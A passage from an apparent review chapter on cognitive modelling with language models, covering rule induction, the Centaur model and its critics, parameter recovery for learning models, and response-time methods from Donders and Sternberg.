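A rule-learning study from Brown University, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026), compared language models with an unusually successful process model. It reused an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five objects that varied in shape, size and colour, picked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. Of the 112 possible rules, 34 needed only "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

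The best existing account of how people do this was a Bayesian language-of-thought model. It combines logical concepts from a library into candidate rules, then gives each rule a probability based on how simple it is and how well it fits the examples so far.

In the first experiment, ten language models did the task from written descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle". On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for the simpler rules and 73.7% for the harder ones. People were right 93.2% and 79.2% of the time. Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, came closer to people on both, with 96.9% and 78.4%.

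The second experiment also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. For the simpler rules, its answers agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so the two probably had a common source. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. When the true rule was "blue or green", the Bayesian model arrived at "not yellow", while GPT-4 said "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which leaves out blue circles. GPT-4 tended to combine descriptions of the examples it had seen. For the harder rules, none of its final answers referred to the other objects in the set.

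In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, adjusting about 2% of its weights, and tested it on new lists of objects. Its probability of calling an object wudsy explained 84.8% of the variance in the share of people who did so, more than the Bayesian model explained after being fitted to the same people. Fine-tuning on the correct answers instead explained only 57.6%, so training on people's answers had taught Gemma something about their mistakes as well as the rules. In the fourth experiment, they left 20 rules out of the training, and the fit on those rules was no worse. The good fit did not extend to rules about the majority or minority colour, which used a concept that was absent from the training.

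Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models are not just implementing the Bayesian model, since they would then be unlikely to fit people better than it does and state different rules. They suggest that people, too, may string examples together instead of looking for a short rule. This is possible, but the different rules came from GPT-4 and the better fit came from Gemma, and nobody knows which rules people use. When earlier researchers asked people to describe their rules, the descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be applying. Loo and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the logical concepts, the way of revising hypotheses, or both account for the better fit.

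Outside researchers read the results differently. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, the psychologist David Badre says they suggest that the networks rely on computations similar to people's. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown, points out that training a model to predict human language already rewards it for imitating people, which makes it hard to tell whether the model shares principles with people or only imitates them. Fine-tuning on people's answers makes this problem worse.

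### How Centaur works and what it can predict

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of fine-tuning to 160 experiments at once. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains transcripts of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks that include gambling, memory, categorisation and planning. Each transcript gives the instructions, followed by what the participant saw and did on each trial. The team froze the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added small trainable modules amounting to 0.15% of its parameters. They trained these modules for about five days on one graphics processor so that the model would assign higher probability to the participants' choices.

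The modules contain about 100 million parameters, or roughly ten for every choice in the data. A naive BIC would add a penalty of about 1.7 billion for them, more than a hundred times the largest possible improvement from a better fit. Binz and colleagues instead tested the model on held-out data, training on 90% of the participants in each experiment and testing on the rest.

Centaur's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology, such as prospect theory for gambles. These scores correspond to giving a typical choice probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama scored close to the specialised models without any training on these experiments.

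The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Namazova and colleagues note that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately and then predict that person's other choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people's choices, but it could use the earlier trials in each transcript to adapt to that person's habits. A learning model with fixed parameters can update the value of each button after each trial, but it can't adjust its learning rate for someone who learns slowly.

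Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from anything in the training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the original, a person picks one of two spaceships, flies to one of two planets, and chooses an alien who may have treasure. Each ship usually goes to the same planet but sometimes to the other one. If a rare flight leads to treasure, somebody acting from habit will take the same ship again, while somebody who plans ahead will take the other ship, which usually goes to the planet where the treasure was.

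| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm" | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | Entire domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur did best every time, and it did well in six more new experiments, which included moral decisions and economic games. But the size of its lead depends on the model it is compared with. On Maggie's farm, the specialised model was not much better than random guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues point out that the specialised model's parameters came from the spaceship version. When they fitted a similar model to people who had done the carpet version, it scored 0.59 on unseen participants, so the mismatched parameters explain little of the gap on that task. In logical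 reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%.

The team also compared Centaur's predictions with people's response times. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. In the published version, the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions, together with differences between individuals and tasks, accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned from people's choices, so the result mostly reflects its good fit to those choices.

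The team also used a linear formula to predict brain activity from activity inside the model, region by region, for 94 people who had done the two-step task in a scanner. Centaur's internal activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although neither model had seen any brain data. In a second test, with five people who read 1,000 sentences, the advantage was tiny and was not statistically significant for any single layer of the network. The first result suggests that training on choices brought out information that brains also carry during the task. This could be something as basic as which options had recently been rewarded, which any competent player has to track.

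### Prediction without a mechanism

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, and that Centaur doesn't. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts to build a single program that explains behaviour in many tasks. Those programs cannot produce certain patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better memory for long lists than for short ones. Orr and colleagues think the method behind Centaur would easily reproduce such patterns if they appeared in the training data.

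This objection is much like Roberts and Pashler's, and it gives good reason to doubt that the method explains anything about people. It is less convincing against the finished model, whose predictions could turn out to be wrong. In one economic experiment, people predicted other people's choices better than those of an artificial player with similar statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial player 35% of the time. A system that fitted everything equally well wouldn't have shown this difference, but nobody can say what produces it in Centaur.

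Binz and colleagues also claimed that Centaur was the first model to meet most of the criteria that the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed for a unified theory of the mind, which include learning from the environment and working in real time. Orr and colleagues answer that the claim confuses the training process with the finished model, whose weights no longer change. They are right about the weights, but Centaur can still adapt to earlier trials in its input. Their point about time seems harder to answer, since Centaur's speed depends on the computer it runs on.

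They also point out that people and Centaur did not do quite the same task. The original participants often saw pictures and had time limits, while Centaur received a written description. Researchers could give the written version to people and check whether they behave as the original participants did, but the Centaur team has not done this.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could produce. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers's group found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that suitable prompts led it to report reaction times of one millisecond. The digit result is more informative because it suggests that training on millions of human choices did not give Centaur anything like a human limit on short-term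 memory.

Da Pelo and colleagues think the claims for Centaur rest on functionalism, which Binz and colleagues never defend. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. But what a state does includes its effects on other mental states, so even a functionalist would want to know what happens between the question and the answer. To conclude from matching choices alone that Centaur is a model of cognition, one needs the more radical view that only outputs matter, which few philosophers would accept today. Someone who only wants to predict choices doesn't need either view.

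Da Pelo and colleagues assessed Centaur's internal workings against four features that a humanlike system should have in the two-step task: it should update its estimates after each reward, plan using the odds of each flight, retain information between steps, and have a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with retaining information. Their conclusion about memory limits is fair, but those about learning and planning are questionable. They ruled out trial-by-trial learning because Centaur's weights are frozen, but a network with frozen weights can still keep a running estimate in its internal activity. They also ruled out planning because the design includes no explicit planning step, without examining what the trained network computes.

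Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether ordinary language models could predict people's two-step choices as well as Centaur. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the models could look up a file that listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. The experiment shows that a model can get a decent score in a very unhumanlike way, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce without that information.

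Their brain experiment has a similar weakness. They asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each step, and the answers correlated with people's scans at up to 0.93, while Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37. But the prompt included an example of typical activity levels. Some regions are always more active than others in this task, so a model could score well by giving nearly the same answer every time. For Centaur, the researchers predicted how a region's activity changed from trial to trial, so a constant answer would have been useless. Da Pelo and colleagues say that the two figures are not comparable.

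### Removing the task

If Centaur predicts people's behaviour by working through the task as they do, its predictions should be much worse when the instructions don't make the task clear. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Centaur might have inferred the missing information from the rest of the text, so Liu and Ding (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*

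They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, for instance, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving a bare series of letters.

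Centaur did worse after every change, so it does use the text. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or misleading, and on two when it was given only the letters.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the answers. The test with misleading instructions is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the record showed participants pressing other keys despite the instruction. A person asked to predict the next key would also have ignored the instruction.

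The bare letters are a more serious problem for Centaur. They contain no trees, gardens or rewards, so Centaur can't learn about the task from them and can only use patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one or to alternate. If such patterns are enough to beat a specialised model, beating that model isn't good evidence that Centaur gives a better account of learning or judgement. Such a result may also mean that the specialised models leave out simple habits they should include.

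### Running Centaur on its own

A model that relied heavily on people's tendency to repeat themselves should have trouble when it has to make its own choices. Namazova and colleagues tested this with a task in which one button gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped after 50 trials. People usually notice the swap within several trials, but Centaur's choices shifted only weakly. In some runs it pressed the same button to the end, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. Plain Llama adapted more convincingly, even though it was worse at predicting individual choices.

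The comparison data in this test came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner rather than from people, so they can't show exactly how far Centaur is from human behaviour. But the difference from Llama suggests that fine-tuning improved prediction and damaged the ability to adapt. This may be because people often repeat their choices, so copying the last choice often gives the right prediction during training. When Centaur is predicting a person, the person's next real choice corrects any mistake, but when it runs alone, it copies its own choices.

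In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must discover a sorting rule, such as matching by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur had no training on this test. It was less accurate than people, stuck to old rules more often, and more often abandoned a rule that was still correct. A specialised model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at producing humanlike ones.

Namazova and colleagues' results for the horizon task conflict with those of Binz and colleagues. People in this task choose between two options that pay different amounts, with either one free choice or six. With six, exploring first makes sense, and people do so. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of choices left as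 people do, and that its choices, unlike people's, did not improve over the six trials.

The two groups may disagree partly because they used different measures. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared the share of good choices at each point in the game. A model could explore about as much as people overall but at different times. The timing matters more here because psychologists designed the task to test whether people explore more when they have more time to use what they learn. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can fit well on average but miss the contrast that an experiment was meant to test.

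### The defence of Centaur

Binz and colleagues have mostly defended Centaur as a useful tool. They propose using it to try out experiments before recruiting people, for example to find the design that produces the largest effect. Russ Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, praised its range in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, calling it the first model to do all these kinds of task the way a human subject would. The team had not answered questions about later criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

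The tests by Namazova and colleagues are a problem even for the modest use of Centaur as a simulated participant, because a simulated participant has to behave like a person without being given a real person's earlier choices. Centaur might still be good enough for some experiments, and researchers could find out which by running it on experiments whose results they already know.

The team concedes more about mechanism than its critics sometimes suggest. The *Nature* version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and leaves turning the model into a theory to future research. It also gives a small example of how this might work. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each one, and they knew how reliable each expert was. The team used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to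 generate an explanation of how people were deciding. In that explanation, people picked the product with more recommendations and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this had an AIC of 181.7, better than the three explanations in the original study.

Centaur's AIC was 72.5, so the proposal was missing something. The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the proposal didn't, and found that people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

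The final model is a theory that anyone can read and test, and the argument for it doesn't require Centaur to think like a person. Centaur only showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where to look for the rest. But the example covers one simple task with fewer than 100 participants, and AIC doesn't penalise ideas that came from looking at the data. A fairer test would be whether the weighted average also predicts the choices of new people.

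## Parameter recovery and what fitted parameters mean

After selecting a process model by comparison, researchers usually interpret its fitted parameters. If the learning model fits a person best with a learning rate of 0.2, they may describe her as a slow learner. If the best-fitting rate for a language model on the same task is 0.5, they may conclude that it learns faster than she does. These interpretations are right only if the fitting procedure finds the correct values and both the person and the language model are doing something like what the parameters describe. Parameter recovery tests only the first condition.

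### Two learners who look alike

The Rescorla–Wagner model from the previous section has a learning rate α and a choice sharpness β (how reliably the learner picks the better button). Suppose that all values start at zero and the left button pays out. A learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5 now values that button at 0.2, so she presses it again with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.2)), or 73%. A learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2 values it at 0.5, but his probability is also 73%, because only the product of α and β matters after one reward. They come apart later:

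| Results from the left button so far | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 73% | 73% |
| Reward, reward | 86% | 82% |
| Reward, no reward | 69% | 62% |
| 20 rewards in a row | 99% | 88% |

A researcher who stopped the experiment after the second choice could not tell these learners apart, even with a million participants. The learners differ in their choice after two rewards, but so slightly that the researcher would need to observe that choice a few hundred times to distinguish them. Statisticians call parameters identifiable if the data can determine their values, and weakly identifiable if very different values fit almost equally well. A better experiment often helps, and here a long run of rewards would quickly separate the two learners.

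### Simulate, refit, compare

Researchers can check in advance whether an experiment is good enough. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the standard recipe:

1. Choose parameter values. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* uses α = 0.2 and β = 3 as an example.
2. Simulate a participant with those values in the planned experiment.
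3. Fit the model to the simulated choices as if they came from a real person.
4. Compare the estimates with the chosen values, and repeat the exercise with many other values.

Wilson and Collins did this for 1,000 simulated learners, who each made 1,000 choices between a slot machine that paid out 20% of the time and one that paid out 80% of the time. The estimates were fairly accurate, but mainly when β was between 1 and 10. If β is very small, the learner chooses almost at random, regardless of what she has learned. If it is very large, she nearly always picks the machine she values more, and raising β further barely changes her choices. The estimates of α were also worse outside this range.

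The simulated values should therefore cover the range found in real participants. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), the researchers first fitted their models to people and then simulated from the range of values they found. They also checked that the parameters were not correlated, since a correlation can mean that one parameter is capturing an effect that another was meant to capture.

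Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, found an example of this in a task with two buttons. They could not recover learning rates above 0.5, and the estimates followed the model's noise parameter instead. The likely reason is that above 0.5 the latest result always determines which button looks better, so a learner who always picks the better-looking button makes the same choices at 0.6 as at 0.9. The halving program and the forgetful one were indistinguishable for the same reason.

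Recovery also tends to get worse as researchers add parameters. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) modelled how people weigh their own payoffs against a stranger's. The correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. It was 0.63 for the seven-parameter version they chose, which may be good enough for describing a population but is poor for describing an individual.

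### What a successful recovery leaves open

Wilson and Collins call a successful recovery a "best-case scenario" because the researcher simulates the data with the same model they then fit. Real behaviour probably comes from something more complicated. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* similarly notes that recovery shows the results are self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality.

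Suppose a person ignores the rewards and tends to press whichever button she has pressed most often lately. Fitting software will still return a learning rate and a choice sharpness for her. The recovery check will still succeed, because it uses only data from simulated learners. Neither step would reveal that she isn't learning from rewards.

Stanley and colleagues describe a subtler version of this problem. If a model of generosity has a term for disliking inequality but none for caring about other people, a kind person will appear to dislike inequality. Even if the estimate is stable, the description of her motives will be wrong.

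### A task that separates gathering evidence from using it

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to fit the same set of parameters to people and language models. The first version appeared in February 2026, and a substantially revised version has a new process model and an exact calculation of the best possible performance.

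In their task, a player sees four buttons, A to D. One shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the others show each colour half the time. In each of 2 to 15 sampling rounds, some buttons are hidden, and the player presses one of the others and sees a colour. At the end, the player says which button was biased towards red. Only this last answer scores points, unlike in an ordinary slot-machine task, where each choice both provides information and earns money.

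Bayes' rule gives the right conclusion from any set of results. Each button starts with a probability of 0.25. Suppose A shows red. The chance of this is 0.9 if A is the biased button and 0.5 if another button is. The new probability for A is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.225 / 0.6 = 0.375

and each of the others falls to about 0.21. If A had shown green, its probability would have dropped to 0.0625. Green is much stronger evidence than red, and it takes three reds to outweigh one green.

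In one published game of 15 rounds, A showed three reds and one green, C showed five reds and two greens, and B and D each showed one of each colour. The probability of being the biased button was then 44% for A, 29% for C, and 14% each for B and D. A was the biased button, although C had the highest probability until round 11, when it showed green and its probability fell from 62% to 24%.

A player who plays optimally would succeed in 41.7% of two-round games and 83.4% of 15-round games, or 67.8% on average. Guiomar and colleagues calculated these rates by working backwards from the final choice through all 490,314 possible combinations of results. With the settings they used, a player can do exactly as well by following a much simpler sampling rule, always pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be the biased one. Near-optimal sampling is therefore not evidence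 that a player plans ahead.

### Memory, strategy, bias and occlusion

The process model starts from this ideal player and adds parameters for the ways in which real players fall short. Each red is worth ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 points of evidence for the button that showed it, and each green is worth ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. A button's score H is the sum of its evidence, with each result multiplied by a weight w. The memory parameter sets the weights. (Guiomar and colleagues call it β, but λ avoids confusion with choice sharpness.) In round t, a result from round u has the weight

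- w = e^(−λ(t − u)) if λ is positive, so that older results fade
- w = 1 if λ is zero, which is perfect memory
- w = e^(λ(u − 1)) if λ is negative, so that the first results dominate.

The value fitted to people was 0.08, which gives a result from ten rounds ago a little less than half the weight of the latest one. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the value at low reasoning effort was −2.34. At that value, the second result has about a tenth of the weight of the first, and the third less than a hundredth.

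Two strategy parameters determine how strongly the scores guide the player. For the final choice, the probability of naming button k is proportional to

ω_k × e^(κH_k)

where κ is the sharpness of the final choice and ω_k is a bias towards or against that button regardless of evidence. With perfect memory and no bias, a player with κ = 1 names each button as often as it is likely to be right, so she would name A 44% of the time in the game above. At κ = 1.7, the value for people, this rises to 57%. At 10.5, the value for the optimal player, it is 99%.

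For the sampling rounds, the probability of pressing button k is proportional to

ω′_k × e^(m(n/T)H_k + γr_k − θz_k)

Here n is one more than the number of valid samples so far, and T is the number of rounds. The player relies more on the evidence as the game goes on, at a rate set by m. The sampling biases ω′ are separate from the biases for the final choice. The inertia parameter γ makes the player more likely to press the last button again (r_k is 1 for that button and 0 for the rest), and the occlusion parameter θ makes the player less likely to press hidden buttons, for which z_k is 1. Another parameter gives the probability of an invalid answer.

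### Similar success by different routes

The researchers tested 46 people, who played 100 games each, and 28 language models, which played at least 1,400 games each. Eight of the models played at both low and high reasoning effort. To find out where a player went wrong, the researchers kept the player's samples but replaced the final answer with the one Bayes' rule would give. The resulting gain in success is the player's inference loss. The remaining gap to the optimum is the sampling loss.

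| | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | about 61% |
| Eight models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 | about 60% |

People and reasoning models do about equally well, but people are better at choosing what to look at and the models are better at drawing conclusions from it. A benchmark that recorded only success would have missed this difference. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sampling loss of 2.8 points, and neither of its losses differed significantly from the human ones.

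Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote more in each sampling round than before the final answer, so the smaller improvement in sampling was not due to a lack of reasoning there. From low to high effort, its memory parameter rose from −2.34 to −0.05 and its final sharpness from 0.25 to 1.60, bringing both much closer to the human values. But m, which controls how strongly evidence guides sampling, fell from 2.04 to 0.45, compared with a human value of 1.74. The two values of m are hard to compare because at low effort the scores reflected little except the first result.

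Guiomar and colleagues say that such changes in memory and final sharpness move the models towards the human region of the parameter space. The same changes also move them towards the optimum, and the models ended up better at inference than people. Any two systems that get good at the task will have a memory parameter near zero and a fairly high final sharpness, so the models may resemble people only because both are good at the task.

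Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found a similar weakness in gathering information. They fitted choice models to the decisions of people and language models in two slot-machine tasks. When the odds were fixed, language models that reasoned before answering sought out uncertain options about as much as people did. With four machines whose payouts drifted, the models explored less effectively than people.

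### Do the parameters describe what the players do?

Guiomar and colleagues ran the checks that Wilson and Collins recommend. They simulated games from each player's fitted values, refitted the model 15 times, and report that this recovered the parameters, though they show the result in a plot without giving correlations. They also changed one parameter at a time in the version fitted to the optimal player. Lowering the final sharpness raised only inference loss, by 39 points. Lowering m or θ raised only sampling loss, by 7 and 5 points respectively. Poor memory raised both losses. Different parameters therefore affect behaviour differently, as identifiability requires.

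The fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a baseline for all 38 players (people as a group, the optimal player and 36 combinations of model and reasoning effort). The baseline was easy to beat, because it only used how often each player picked each button. A comparison with a rival strategy would have been more informative. For example, a player might ignore Bayes' rule and name the button with the highest proportion of reds. In the 15-round game this gives the right answer, since A showed red in three out of four presses and C in five out of seven. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote out this comparison before answering A. The trace may not be faithful, but the strategy is plausible, and it isn't what the process model describes. The two rules would give different answers if one button had shown a single red and another nine reds and a green. A player using the proportion rule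 would pick the first button, while by Bayes' rule the second is about 22 times as likely.

The optimal player provides a direct test, because its strategy is known. It presses the available button that is most likely to be biased, and has no tendency to repeat itself. Yet the fitted model gives it an inertia of 0.65, which almost doubles the odds of pressing the same button again. In the model's equations, evidence has little influence on early sampling, whereas the optimal player follows the evidence from the start. Inertia probably makes up the difference. If a language model had received this value, readers could easily have concluded that it had a habit of repeating itself. Several of the language models had a fitted inertia of exactly 0.05, the lowest value the researchers allowed, so we can't tell from the fits whether those models tend to switch buttons.

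The researchers acknowledge that memory is hard to estimate for players who answer nearly at random. If κ in the equation for the final choice is close to zero, the scores barely affect the answer, so it hardly matters how the player weighted the evidence. The larger version of Centaur had a memory parameter of 0.06, closer to the human 0.08 than that of any model with extended reasoning. This similarity means very little, because Centaur's final sharpness was 0.07, it strongly preferred button A, and its success rate was near the 25% expected from guessing.

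Centaur's failure also adds to the evidence that a model can predict people's choices without being able to make them. It did no better than comparable Llama models, so its training on human behaviour did not give it the strategy people use for this task.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all 46 people, although individual success ranged from about 37% to 77%. The final sharpness of 1.7 could therefore describe a typical person, or it could be a compromise between people who nearly always follow the evidence and others who often guess. Fitting each person separately would be harder with only 100 games each, but it would show whether the language models resemble any actual player.

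### Looking for the fitted process in gpt-oss-20b

The researchers also looked for signs of the fitted process in the activity inside gpt-oss-20b. They recorded 50 games at each level of effort. In each round, they averaged the activity over the last five tokens of the reasoning trace, which gave 2,880 numbers for each of the network's 24 layers. A linear formula predicted the chosen button from these numbers with R² above 0.8 (1 would be perfect), but a formula trained at one level of effort failed at the other.

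They then calculated the average activity for each choice and followed one game in which the evidence shifted from C to A around round 11. At high effort, the activity was closest to the average for C until round 12, then moved away and settled near the average for A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near the average for C throughout. The fitted parameters had predicted this difference, since they implied almost perfect memory at high effort and stubborn memory at low effort.

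This is a useful but modest link between behaviour and internal activity. The trajectory comes from a single game, and the researchers point out that the evidence is correlational. Both of the reasoning traces they publish end by naming the chosen button, so activity from the last five tokens may reflect the model writing out its answer and reveal little about how it weighed the evidence. The researchers did not look for the fitted variables inside the network. To show that the activity near A causes the answer A, they would have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

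### What changes when the participant is a language model

Some assumptions behind parameter fitting hold for people but not for language models. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model to the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model in a task with two options, X and Y. They ran each language model 200 times per condition, with 100 choices per run, and treated the runs as simulated participants.

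Fitted learning rates vary across two hundred people partly because people learn differently, whereas across two hundred runs of one language model with the same prompt and settings, they vary only because of chance in the rewards and in token sampling. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that separate runs may be independent draws from one model's possible answers, but warns that counting them as independent participants overstates the sample size. More runs give a more precise estimate for that model with that prompt, but no information about other models.

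In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) recommends deciding beforehand what counts as an independent unit. In a comparison of models, the unit is the model, and a researcher can average each model's runs into one figure. In a study of how wording affects one model, the unit is the prompt. The same issue arises with human data. Guiomar and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the 4,600 human games were independent, although each person contributed 100 of them, so the margins are probably too narrow.

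The sources of noise also differ between people and language models. When a person doesn't always pick the option she values more, researchers attribute this to a lapse or to deliberate exploration. A language model's choices also vary because of its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. For a model that answers in a single token, doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of the odds between two options. Halving β in the Rescorla–Wagner model has the same effect. A language model that picks the left button 86% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it 71% of the time at temperature 2, and the fitted β would drop by half even though the network hadn't changed. In a reasoning model, temperature affects every token of the trace, so its effect on the final choice is harder to predict.

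In practice temperature often matters less than this suggests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that the overall pattern of decisions stayed the same at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues saw no basic shift in exploration strategy. This may be because many models put nearly all the probability on one option. An option with a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 still has 97% at temperature 2. But the fitted values can change even when the overall pattern doesn't, so researchers who compare a model's β with a person's should report the temperature and try several.

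Wang and colleagues obtained almost the same β in nearly every condition, but for a different reason. They capped β at 5, and almost all the estimates were above 4.98. Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at the edge of its allowed range is often a red flag. When X and Y each paid out a quarter of the time, the DeepSeek model at temperature 0 switched after only 3% of its failures. A learner who values one option at 0.25 and the other at zero would need a β of about 14 to be that persistent, and with a β of 5 she would stay only 78% of the time. The language models may choose that rigidly, or they may tend to repeat choices, which the learning model doesn't account for. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as rigidity, but suggest adding a repetition term to test whether the learning model is wrong.

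The one clear exception was Gemini at temperature 2 when X was the better option. Its β fell to 0.93, and its average reward fell from 74 per 100 choices to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid outputs, which made up about 2% of the total and which they counted as unrewarded choices. About two invalid outputs per 100 choices can't directly account for 24 lost rewards, so most of the drop probably came from noisier choices. Still, counting invalid outputs as choices means the learning model is fitted to formatting errors as if they were decisions.

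Wording can also affect the estimates. The models in this experiment almost always started with X, and an early reward then kept them there. A researcher who never swapped the labels might think that a preference for the first option was a fact about learning. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* uses bias terms to account for such preferences, which were sometimes large. GPT-5 mini at low effort had a sampling bias of 0.59 for A and 0.02 for D, while people's biases ranged only from 0.22 to 0.28. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tried 30 versions of the prompt on five cognitive tasks and found that changing the wording could reverse which of two models looked better. The decision patterns in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers* were more stable, and persisted when the scenarios were changed to economic or medical ones and when the models were told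 to play different people.

Even a parameter with its own term in the equations may describe the experiment more than the participant. In the button task, people played on a screen where hidden buttons could not be pressed, while the language models could type any letter. People had an occlusion parameter of 29, compared with 3 to 9 for most of the language models, but this difference may reflect the screen rather than how careful people were about hidden buttons.

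## Response times as evidence about process

Timing distinguished the two sorting programs only on the assumption that each comparison takes one second. With people, psychologists have to work out from experiments what the steps are and how long each one takes.

### Subtraction and additive factors

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders began timing mental steps in the 1860s. In one experiment, a person heard a syllable and repeated it as quickly as possible. This took 201 milliseconds (ms) on average when he knew the syllable would be "ki", and 284 ms when it could be any of several. In a third version, he heard any of the syllables but had to respond only to "ki", which took 237 ms. Donders concluded from the differences between these times that telling the syllables apart took 36 ms and choosing what to say took another 47 ms.

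The subtraction works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. But someone who expects "ki" can get their mouth ready in advance, so the harder versions of the task may also have changed how people prepared.

In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg varied how often people had to repeat the same mental step instead of adding a new kind of step. Participants memorised one to six digits, saw a test digit, and indicated whether it was on the list. Their average response time increased almost linearly with the length of the list and was about 397 ms plus 38 ms for each digit on it. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time.

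The line was equally steep for "yes" and "no" answers. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, the "yes" line would be half as steep, because a list of n digits would take n comparisons for a "no" but only (n + 1)/2 on average for a "yes". Sternberg concluded that people search to the end of the list even after finding a match.

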